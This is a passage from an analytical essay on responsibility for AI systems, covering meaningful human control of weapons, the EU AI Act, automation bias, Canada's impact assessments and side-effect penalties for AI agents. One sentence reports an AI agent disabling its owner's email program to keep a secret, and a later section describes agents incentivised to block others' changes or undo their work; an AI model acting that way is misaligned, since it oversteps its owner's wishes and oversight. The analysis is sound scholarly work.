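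Most cases do not require us to go that far. To decide whether we can fairly blame the lift's manufacturer or the operator in Tempe, we need to know what each could have foreseen and what each could have stopped. Those are questions about control, and researchers who put responsibility first would have to answer them before blaming anyone.

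## Control as the organising concept

Researchers who put control first would ask who can determine what a machine does, and whether those people know enough to use that power well. These questions became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control". Philosophers later worked out what could make control meaningful, for cars and hiring software as well as weapons.

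### A demand about weapons

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns to limit the harm weapons do, set out the demand in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The UK government had told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be legal. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control means little until the government explains how much control it has in mind.

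Article 36 wanted control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the area, the target and the likely effects. An operator would have to start the attack with a deliberate action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome. A single attack could hit several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

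Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, said that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" mainly indicates that governments still have to define the concept together. Their proposed ingredients included predictable technology, accurate information for users and enough time for a person to intervene, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. Governments could accept the phrase while disagreeing about the details, which probably helped it to spread. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". The demand could then mean control over a weapon system, over its most important functions or over each attack. For example, a commander who can recall a fleet of drones controls the system but may not be able to choose which lorry a drone hits.

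### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing definition. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia fails the first condition if he knows he should help someone lying hurt in the street but his phobia keeps him indoors, however strong the reasons to go out. Beth, the brainwashed philosopher in Mele's example, fails the second because somebody else installed the process behind her actions, even though it may respond to reasons very well.

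Because the theory is compatibilist, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the dispute about free will that arose for Johnson's account. They treat a machine and the people around it as one extended process through which people act, and turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for that process.

They call the first requirement tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander refuses to attack buildings with children inside and uses a system to check for them. The system tracks the facts if both of these are true:

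1. If children were present, it would report them.
2. If no children were present, it would not report any.

It must also track her reasons by holding fire when it finds children and by changing its behaviour if she has good grounds to change her plan.

A system can be right many times without tracking anything relevant. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The AI agent that disabled its email program to protect a secret had a different fault. It responded to its owner's wish for secrecy but not to the owner's presumable wish to keep receiving email.

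The second requirement is tracing. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold those effects against her. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

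Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's earlier choices to the choices of many people. A pilot who will depend on a collision-avoidance system should check before take-off, or have others check, that it will let him do what he ought to. The system's designers must give him one that he can check.

It matters that the same person understands both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups have the necessary understanding between them, but no single person has all of it, which leaves a responsibility gap.

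### A button and a flood barrier

Suppose a soldier presses a button whenever a light comes on, and a weapon then fires at whatever its sensors have detected. She helps to cause every shot. But she would also press the button if a school bus had set off the light, so her presence does not make the weapon any more responsive to the reasons for sparing children. If the sensors cannot tell a bus from an army lorry, the system fails the tracking condition. She cannot satisfy the tracing condition either, because she does not know what turns the light on. Unless a designer or commander knows this and accepts responsibility, the system also fails the tracing condition, even though a person operates it.

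A flood barrier that closes by itself when the sea reaches a certain height can meet both conditions with no operator present. Suppose officials chose the height by weighing the danger to homes against the delay to ships, engineers know how the barrier could fail, and all of them expect to answer for it. Even if they are asleep when it closes, it closes for the reason they built it, and it would have stayed open at a lower tide. If small boats might be in the gap, the barrier would also have to detect them, or the officials would have to keep them out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count such changes to a machine's surroundings, which resemble Robbins's envelopment, as a way of gaining control.

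It is harder to say whether a weapon without an operator could pass. Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's procedures for choosing targets would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require somebody to be directing the weapon at the time. But they doubt that commanders can yet plan well enough. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether their own staff could switch it off in time.

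The tracing condition, as worded, is easy to satisfy. Almost any large company employs somebody who is "in the position to understand" what its product might do and whom people would blame. Elsewhere, the same account has a much stricter requirement, for people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Only that version would have much effect on how companies behave.

### Tracking and tracing in Tempe

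The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably wanted it to avoid people crossing the road, but the software assigned a pedestrian the goal of crossing only if she was at a crosswalk. A crosswalk is a sign that people may cross, as snow was a sign of wolves, but people also cross elsewhere. The one-second braking delay responded to a human reason, Uber's wish to avoid unnecessary hard braking. But that reason is trivial compared with the reason not to kill somebody, and the software could not weigh one against the other.

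Both conditions apply to people and machines together, so Uber could rightly reply that the system included the operator, who was there to respond when the software did not. But the system has to respond in a sufficient range of circumstances, which should include ordinary lapses of attention by someone with little to do. Uber had little protection against such lapses because it had removed the second person from the car and seldom checked the videos.

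It is less clear whether the car meets the tracing condition. On the lenient reading it does, because the engineers who programmed the delay were in a position to understand what it could do to a pedestrian if the operator failed to act. The strict reading also requires at least one of them to have felt answerable for a crash, although the company had given the job of intervening to the operator. If the engineers relied on the operator while she relied on the car, the Tempe crash resembles the case of the programmers and the commanders.

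### Four properties for designers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers could work towards. Van den Hoven is a co-author, so the paper develops the theory rather than testing it independently. It illustrates the properties with two imagined systems, a self-driving car with a supervising driver and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

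| Property | In the hiring program | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit domain that covers where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can | The employer states which values the program must respect, such as avoiding discrimination | Uber mapped its routes, but its software assigned no crossing goal to people away from crosswalks |
| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Employer, applicants and program mean the same thing by "teamwork" | The software left hard braking to the operator without alerting her when the delay began |
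| Ability and authority that match responsibility | A manager who signs every recommendation unread has authority but no real ability to choose | The operator had to handle emergencies, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Links between the machine's actions and people's decisions | A rejected applicant's score leads back to whoever set the pass mark | Investigators could link the delay to a decision by Uber |

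The first property extends "operational design domain", a car industry term for the conditions a driving system is built to handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but it should be used only to hit nails. They concede that the moral limits will stay blurred because people disagree about values, and that designers may have to conclude that some jobs should not go to AI at all.

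They adapt the third property from Flemisch and colleagues, who put it as a ranking:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability, authority and responsibility cannot be measured on one scale, but the ranking can be checked for each person and each task. The operator in Tempe had full authority over the brakes, but automation complacency reduced her ability to use them in time. The ranking does not excuse her for streaming television, which she was able not to do. Uber's managers can also be held responsible, since they had the ability and the authority to put a second person back in the car.

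The links in the fourth property run both backward and forward. A backward link lets investigators trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it. With a forward link, the people making those decisions know at the time that they are responsible. In the Tempe crash, the car's logs provided a good backward link, but logs cannot create a forward link, and of the two, only a forward link could have prevented the crash.

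### Independence without responsibility

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, also uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but to separate the autonomy of people from that of machines. She thinks that philosophers introduced control because autonomy alone may not be enough to make anyone responsible. Her argument has four main steps:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it has control over it, which requires a decision process that responds to reasons and is the agent's own.
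2. Making the process one's own includes recognising that other people may demand reasons and hold one to account.
3. Machines can operate independently, but they cannot take part in this exchange of demands and reasons.
4. Therefore, a machine's independence does not make it responsible, and people must keep control over decisions about life and death.

Autonomy is not enough for responsibility, which is easiest to see in people. A surgeon can be as self-governing as anyone and still not be responsible for a power cut during an operation, because she had no control over it. The claim is also right for machines, but it is not very controversial, since few philosophers believe that operating independently is enough to make a machine responsible. Battaglia also describes proper autonomy as including responsiveness to reasons and accountability. If it does, it already includes much of what she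 says control has to add.

The second half of the conclusion needs another premise. Lives depend on automatic sprinkler systems, which are not responsible for anything, but nobody concludes that a person must approve each use of them. Battaglia could answer that killing differs from rescue because the victim is entitled to a decision made by a person who can justify it. Many people share that view, but it is a claim about what we owe victims rather than about what control is.

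### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Before Article 36 published its paper, Directive 3000.09 from the US Department of Defense (2012) already used the United States' own phrase, requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text but kept the phrase. Breaking Defense reported that the revision was not a major change and did not ban any particular weapon.

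The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It covers three kinds of weapon.

| Kind of weapon | The operator's part | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack, but need not select the target | Needed, except for certain defences against urgent or massed attacks that target objects, not people |
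| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

When the directive requires special approval, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. Just Security notes that academics more often speak of a person "in the loop", which roughly matches the first row, or "on the loop", which is closest to the second.

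Whether a weapon falls in the first row depends on how specifically the operator has identified the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a particular model does not. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against one formation and autonomous when she sends it to find any tank of that model.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clarify the phrase. Some of its other requirements are more precise. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or seek an operator's input. This is a form of tracking, although the reasons tracked are the commander's. Controls must also show trained operators which actions the system will take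 and which it leaves to them. A similar rule for test cars would arguably have required Uber to tell its operator that the software was delaying braking.

The phrase may also become law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, alongside a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The committee finished the draft in June 2026.

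### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the consensus goes no further, because even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. Project Ploughshares says the United States and some other influential countries fear the phrase would bring scrutiny of their armed forces.

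The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of that year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that this decision does not itself restrict any weapon.

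Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries support binding rules, and the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one opponent can block a proposal.

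The dispute is about both whether to have a treaty and what it should ban. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and also any autonomous weapon that targets people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The second ban would apply however well a commander understood and limited the weapon, so its supporters need a reason besides control, such as the belief that machines should never decide to kill people.

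### Oversight in the EU AI Act

*Human-controllable AI* (2025), one of several works that apply meaningful human control well beyond weapons, presents human control and accountability as the two sides of the concept. The European Union has made a civilian version of the concept law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though it does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

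Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

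These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

A manager using the hiring program in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example could have every power that Article 14 lists and still approve each recommendation without thinking. Article 14 gives overseers the means to correct a system, but those means are useful only if overseers use them.

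### Overseers who follow the machine

There is good evidence that overseers often fail to correct machines. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
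|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. These specialists were looking at still images and had far more time than a driver has before a crash. The study was small, and a hospital would probably not keep a system that was wrong about 12 of 40 scans, so the figures show how people respond to a machine's errors rather than how many patients those errors would harm.

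This is a serious objection to rules that treat the presence of a competent person as a safeguard. It is less serious for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that designers need psychological evidence about whether people can do the job assigned to them. To collect this evidence, an employer or hospital could plant errors and count how many its overseers catch before relying on them. If the overseers caught one in five, under the third property the organisation could not make them responsible for the rest, and it would have to improve the machine, the training or the division of work.

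Human oversight can also fail because a person overrules a machine that was right. Measuring control by how often people intervene would count this mistake as more control, but the tracking condition would not, because it requires the people and the machine together to respond to the right reasons.

### Whose control, and over what

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that "meaningful human control" is ill defined. With the hospital's program for deciding which patients can go home, the doctor controls whether to accept its advice, the hospital controls whether to buy it, and the developer controls the data it learns from. The patient may control none of these, although the decision affects her most. Someone who says the program is under human control could mean control by the doctor, the hospital or the developer.

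In Battaglia's summary, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control of weapons three purposes. It should allow people to prevent harm when a weapon malfunctions, make clear who is responsible, and ensure that people rather than machines decide matters of life, bodily safety and property. A weapon that commanders understand thoroughly and confine to an empty stretch of sea might meet the first two requirements but fail the third, because the weapon selects which ship to sink. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and disagree about whether it banned that weapon.

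The remedy is the one Castelfranchi and Falcone offered for autonomy, which is to specify who has control and over what. This makes the term longer and less useful as a slogan, but it still has content. The soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control on any of the readings, so a rule requiring such control would at least exclude jobs like hers.

### Control in the service of a bad purpose

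People can control a system well and still use it for a bad purpose, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack that gives her side an advantage. The weapon's behaviour fits her intentions and reasons, and she understands both the weapon and her own guilt. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, and that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

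This conclusion is in some tension with their definition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. They admit that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. If the relevant reasons include those of the civilians under attack, the weapon fails the definition because it does not respond to them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues lean towards this broader reading, since they want the hiring program to respect applicants' reasons as well as the employer's.

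Each reading has a drawback. If only the reasons of the people in charge count, control remains a fairly clear idea, but it cannot explain what is wrong with the commander's attack. Control can explain this if everyone's reasons count, but only after we have worked out what each person is owed and how to settle conflicts between them. In the hiring case, we would have to know how many good applicants the program turns away and what losing the job means to them, which we could not learn from a description of who supervises the program.

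## Impact as the organising concept

A good applicant who misses out on a job because of a hiring program is no better off if somebody supervised the program well. An approach based on impact starts from her loss. Impact is the morally relevant difference that a system makes to people or other beings. Several philosophers have recommended something close to this approach, usually because they doubted that machines are moral agents but did not think they are neutral tools either. Canada and the European Union already classify AI systems partly by what they can do to people.

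### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, divided machines into four kinds of "ethical agent".

| Kind | What puts a machine in it | Example | Autonomy it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has ethically significant consequences | A kettle that can burn your hand | None |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers made it behave well without representing any ethical principle in it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Very little |
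| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and acts on them | A car that steers towards the lane with fewer pedestrians | Enough to apply a principle to new cases by itself |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | An adult human being | Moral autonomy |

Moor's example of an ethical-impact agent is a robot jockey. Camel owners in Qatar used to race with small boys as riders, some of them enslaved, and later replaced them with robots. A trainer works the robot's whip by remote control, so the machine has hardly any engineering autonomy. The robots still greatly improved the boys' lives, provided that nobody put the boys to worse work.

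Formosa and Ryan use the example of a kettle to argue that "agent" makes little sense for something that does not act. They are right about the word, but they also set aside the category the kettle belongs to, because it includes almost every machine. That breadth is an advantage for anyone interested in impact. Machines of the other three kinds have consequences too, so we can compare a kettle, a cash machine and a self-driving car without first deciding which of them reasons about ethics.

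### Moral factors and available actions

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a better term, "moral factor", for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. He was answering philosophers who call speed bumps moral agents because, like police officers, they make drivers slow down. Brey accepts that speed bumps influence moral behaviour, but points out that we can argue with an officer, whereas we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. He therefore keeps "moral agent" for people.

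Factors can be positive or negative relative to some principle, such as safe driving. They are intentional if somebody meant them to contribute in that way, and accidental otherwise. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor, a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental positive one, and oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative one. Some factors act on outcomes directly, while others act through people, like a dashboard light that gets a driver to fasten her seat belt.

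Brey calls the study of these arrangements structural ethics. To judge a camera system in a public square, for example, we would examine the software, the operators' habits, the rules they work under and who can enter the room where recordings are kept, and then recommend changes to any of these. He means this to complement the ethics of individual conduct, and he still assigns responsibility only to people. His category of factors is very wide, since it can include natural objects. He gives no general method for deciding which factors matter most, which an investigator with a limited budget would need.

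Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, in *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009), looked at options instead of outcomes. They define a person's action scheme as the set of actions open to her in a situation, together with how attractive each one is. Artefacts change people's action schemes. Suppose a benefits office moves its applications online and closes half its counters. Most applicants can now apply from home at any hour, but one who cannot use a computer has lost the easiest way to get help, although nobody has refused her anything. Illies and Meijers hold people responsible for the action schemes they create for others, as well as for what they do themselves. Müller makes the related point that technologies make some uses easier, and therefore more frequent, while hindering others.

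A count of accidents would leave out an applicant who gave up. But more options are not always better, since a one-click loan at a ruinous interest rate also adds an option. We still need a moral standard to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Harmless acts that add up

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2013), Floridi described cases in which many actions that are morally neutral, or nearly so, combine to produce something good or bad. Hiring programs can have this effect. Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same program and it makes the same mistakes at every firm, the chance is one in five. Each firm is as accurate as before, but a rejected applicant may now be unable to work in her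 trade.

An investigator who examined the firms one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them, so she would have to start from the applicant. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, give a reason for starting there. They observe that "responsibility" directs attention to whoever acts, while "evil" directs it to whoever suffers, because an action is evil only if it damages or can damage someone or something. They still require the damage to have a source, but allow that the source may be too diffuse to identify.

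Their account also includes damage to things that cannot feel, which is why they prefer the word "damage" to "harm". On this view, corrupting a file could wrong the file itself. Most of us would count only the loss to the people who needed it. A researcher who starts from impact must first decide which kinds of damage count.

Impact includes risks that never turn into harm, which fits Müller's suggestion that the distribution of risk might come before responsibility. In 2007, Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson published a practical way to examine that distribution. They distinguish the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide about it, and consider how these groups overlap. A mountaineer belongs to all three. A pedestrian on a road where a company tests its cars is exposed, may benefit only years later and decides nothing. We can object to that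 arrangement before anyone is hurt, and without predicting who would be to blame.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must score a system's impact before using it to make or support decisions about the public. They do this with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

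Under the wording in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials must state whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and whether they will be brief or last months, years or for ever. They grade the possible effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment from little to very high. They also state what proportion of clients the system will deal with, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly overlooked someone.

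An invented program decides applications for housing benefit. It learned from past decisions, uses tax records and can refuse an applicant without an officer's involvement. Its scores below are also invented, but the maximum scores are real.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Housing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
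| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 94 |

The program's raw score is 94 out of 169, or 56 percent. Mitigation is worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 62 of them (80 percent), it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing.

The result places the system at one of four levels. The Government of Canada amended the rules for each level in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements below are from the November 2024 draft in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

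| Level | Score | Explanation | Expert review | Final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | General account on a public website | None | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Also reasons for each client who is refused | At least one expert | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | As at level II | At least one expert | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
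| IV, very high | 76–100% | As at level II | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

If the department earns 61 mitigation points, the housing program stays at 56 percent and level III, so an officer must make every final decision. With 62 points, its score falls to 79.9, or 47 percent, which puts it at level II, where it may refuse applicants by itself. A single point, perhaps for one more consultation, would therefore decide whether a person has to make the final decision. The size of the deduction is also odd because it is a percentage of the raw score, so a riskier system gets a larger deduction for the same precautions. The deduction is 14.1 points here, compared with 4.5 for a system with a raw score of 30.

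The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a program that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload give it a raw score of 30 and place it at level I, with no deduction. That score was 24 percent of the maximum of 126 in the 2024 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, but it is 18 percent of the maximum on the present scale. The points have no natural unit, and they reflect which concerns officials have agreed to count and how much weight to give them.

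Even so, the procedure reverses the order that the control debate suggests. Officials first estimate the stakes, then work out how much human control the system needs, which seems a sensible way to ration people's attention.

### Risk classes and computing power in the EU

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mostly by use instead of scoring each one. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It lists others as high-risk, including hiring, border control and decisions about public benefits, and these carry the oversight duties that will apply from December 2027. For some systems outside that list, such as chatbots, the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Most of the rest carry few duties or none.

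The housing program would be high-risk because of its use. A department could not lower the program's level by earning another point, which is an advantage over the Canadian method. But two programs with the same use can affect people very differently, and a use that nobody thought to list is unregulated until somebody adds it.

Classification by use does not work for a general-purpose model, which may write poems for one customer and screen tenants for another. The Act instead classifies these models by whether they have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, though a company can contest this presumption.

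Training computation is easy to check and roughly predicts ability, which helps to predict impact, but either prediction can be wrong. A model just below the computation threshold with a hundred million users could affect far more people than one just above it that is used only in a laboratory. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users and level of autonomy.

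### Compared with what

Impact is a difference, so it depends on what we compare the system with. Suppose the office that the housing program replaces wrongly refused 6 percent of eligible applicants, and the program wrongly refuses 4 percent, so the program looks like an improvement. But suppose the department could instead have had officers check every refusal, which would have cut the error to 1 percent. Compared with that option, the program wrongly refuses three more of every hundred eligible applicants. The Canadian questionnaire partly addresses this by requiring departments to state whether they considered doing without automation and what would happen if they did not use the system.

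AI researchers have had to make the baseline exact, because they want to build agents that do a task without damaging everything nobody thought to mention. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give an agent a set of extra goals that it is not supposed to pursue. For each possible action, they calculate how well the agent could achieve each extra goal afterwards, and compare this with how well it could have done so after a moment of doing nothing:

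penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

adjusted reward(a) = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) ÷ scale

Here R is the reward for the task, Q₁ and Q₂ are the attainable values of the extra goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale makes the units irrelevant and can be the sum of the Q values for doing nothing.

Suppose a robot has to clear a table with a vase on it, and its extra goals are to arrange flowers in the vase and to reach the window.

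| Action | R | Q for flowers | Q for window | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Carry the vase to a shelf, then clear the table | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The scale is 5 + 5 = 10. If λ is 10, sweeping is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and carrying is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot saves the vase. If λ is below 4, it breaks the vase, and if λ is above 80, it does nothing. Somebody has to choose λ, and the formula doesn't determine how much a vase is worth.

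The formula also penalises sweeping for making the window easier to reach. This is deliberate, because an agent that greatly increases its own power has changed the world in a way its owner may regret. But it means the formula is a stand-in for impact in the moral sense, since it measures change in what the agent could do, whether that change is good or bad for anyone.

Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that two obvious baselines for measuring impact can give an agent bad incentives. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from making changes, such as eating food from a conveyor belt. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since that would have happened without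 the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoids both problems.

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent still did its task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. The result is encouraging, but these worlds are far simpler than a hospital. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed this line of research in 2021 and still treated the choice of baseline as a main difficulty. Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car at 44 mph, and Uber came close to adopting that standard with its one-second braking delay.

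### Wrongs without culprits

An impact score does not show who must answer for the impact. In the hiring example, the ten firms together seem to have wronged an applicant, yet each can show that its own decision was reasonable. Estlund (2020), writing about unjust social structures, calls this the culprit problem and asks how something can be wrong without any culprits. If it can't be, the applicant has had bad luck and has no complaint.

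Zheng suggests a solution based on distinguishing two kinds of moral criticism. Summative criticism judges someone's conduct, and the penalties attached to it are fair only under certain conditions. Formative criticism aims to improve what people do in future. The firms may not deserve punishment for the first year, when none of them knew that the others used the same program, but we can still tell them and expect at least some to change. In 2016, Floridi went further and proposed assigning responsibility to everyone in the network that produced a harm, regardless of what they intended, much as strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a faulty product without proof of negligence.

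Both replies work by adding a form of responsibility to impact, and the Canadian rules do the same. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no special approval for systems at levels I and II, but the 2024 draft named an official for every level. Somebody has to sign because an impact level alone does not make anyone responsible for apologising to a tenant or paying her back.

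### Totals that hide people

Suppose the housing program gives 99,000 applicants an answer nine weeks sooner, saving them 891,000 weeks of waiting in total, and wrongly refuses 1,000 others, some of whom lose their homes. If we measure every effect on one scale, enough small conveniences will outweigh any number of evictions.

But we don't have to add impacts up. We could report the worst losses separately, or refuse to let other people's convenience justify someone losing their home. The Canadian questionnaire requires departments to say which groups will suffer most, but the scores all go into one total. A ban, like those in the AI Act, is blunter and harder to get round, because no amount of benefit can justify an exemption.

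Some wrongs cause no visible loss. An official might use the program to read an applicant's private messages and never act on them or tell anyone. If impact covers only how people's lives go, the applicant has suffered none. If it also covers violations of her rights, we have to know what those rights are before we can measure the impact, so most of the moral argument comes before the measurement.

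### Forecasts

A department must complete the Canadian assessment when it begins designing a system and again before using it. Nobody can know much about the system's impact when design begins. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat admits that such risks are hard to anticipate fully, and requires departments to review their answers on a schedule and after changes to the system.

Its instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has not investigated its system could therefore get a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem. Telling officials to choose the highest-scoring option instead would be safer and would give them a reason to find out the answer.

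The World Privacy Forum (2024) points out that the departments assess themselves. They also had little to measure themselves against at first. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in parliamentary testimony (openparliament.ca) that people looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

The 2024 draft requires departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. Officials could then treat the assessment as a prediction and compare it with what happened, which would make forecasts easier to improve. The comparison comes too late for the first people affected, so it is a better safeguard when the department can reverse its decisions.

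### Whether the system decides or advises

Engineering autonomy, which impact was supposed to replace, seems to be one of the factors used to assess impact. Officials who fill in the Canadian questionnaire must say whether their system will make the decision or only support an officer who makes it. The AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on how human involvement affects the classification.

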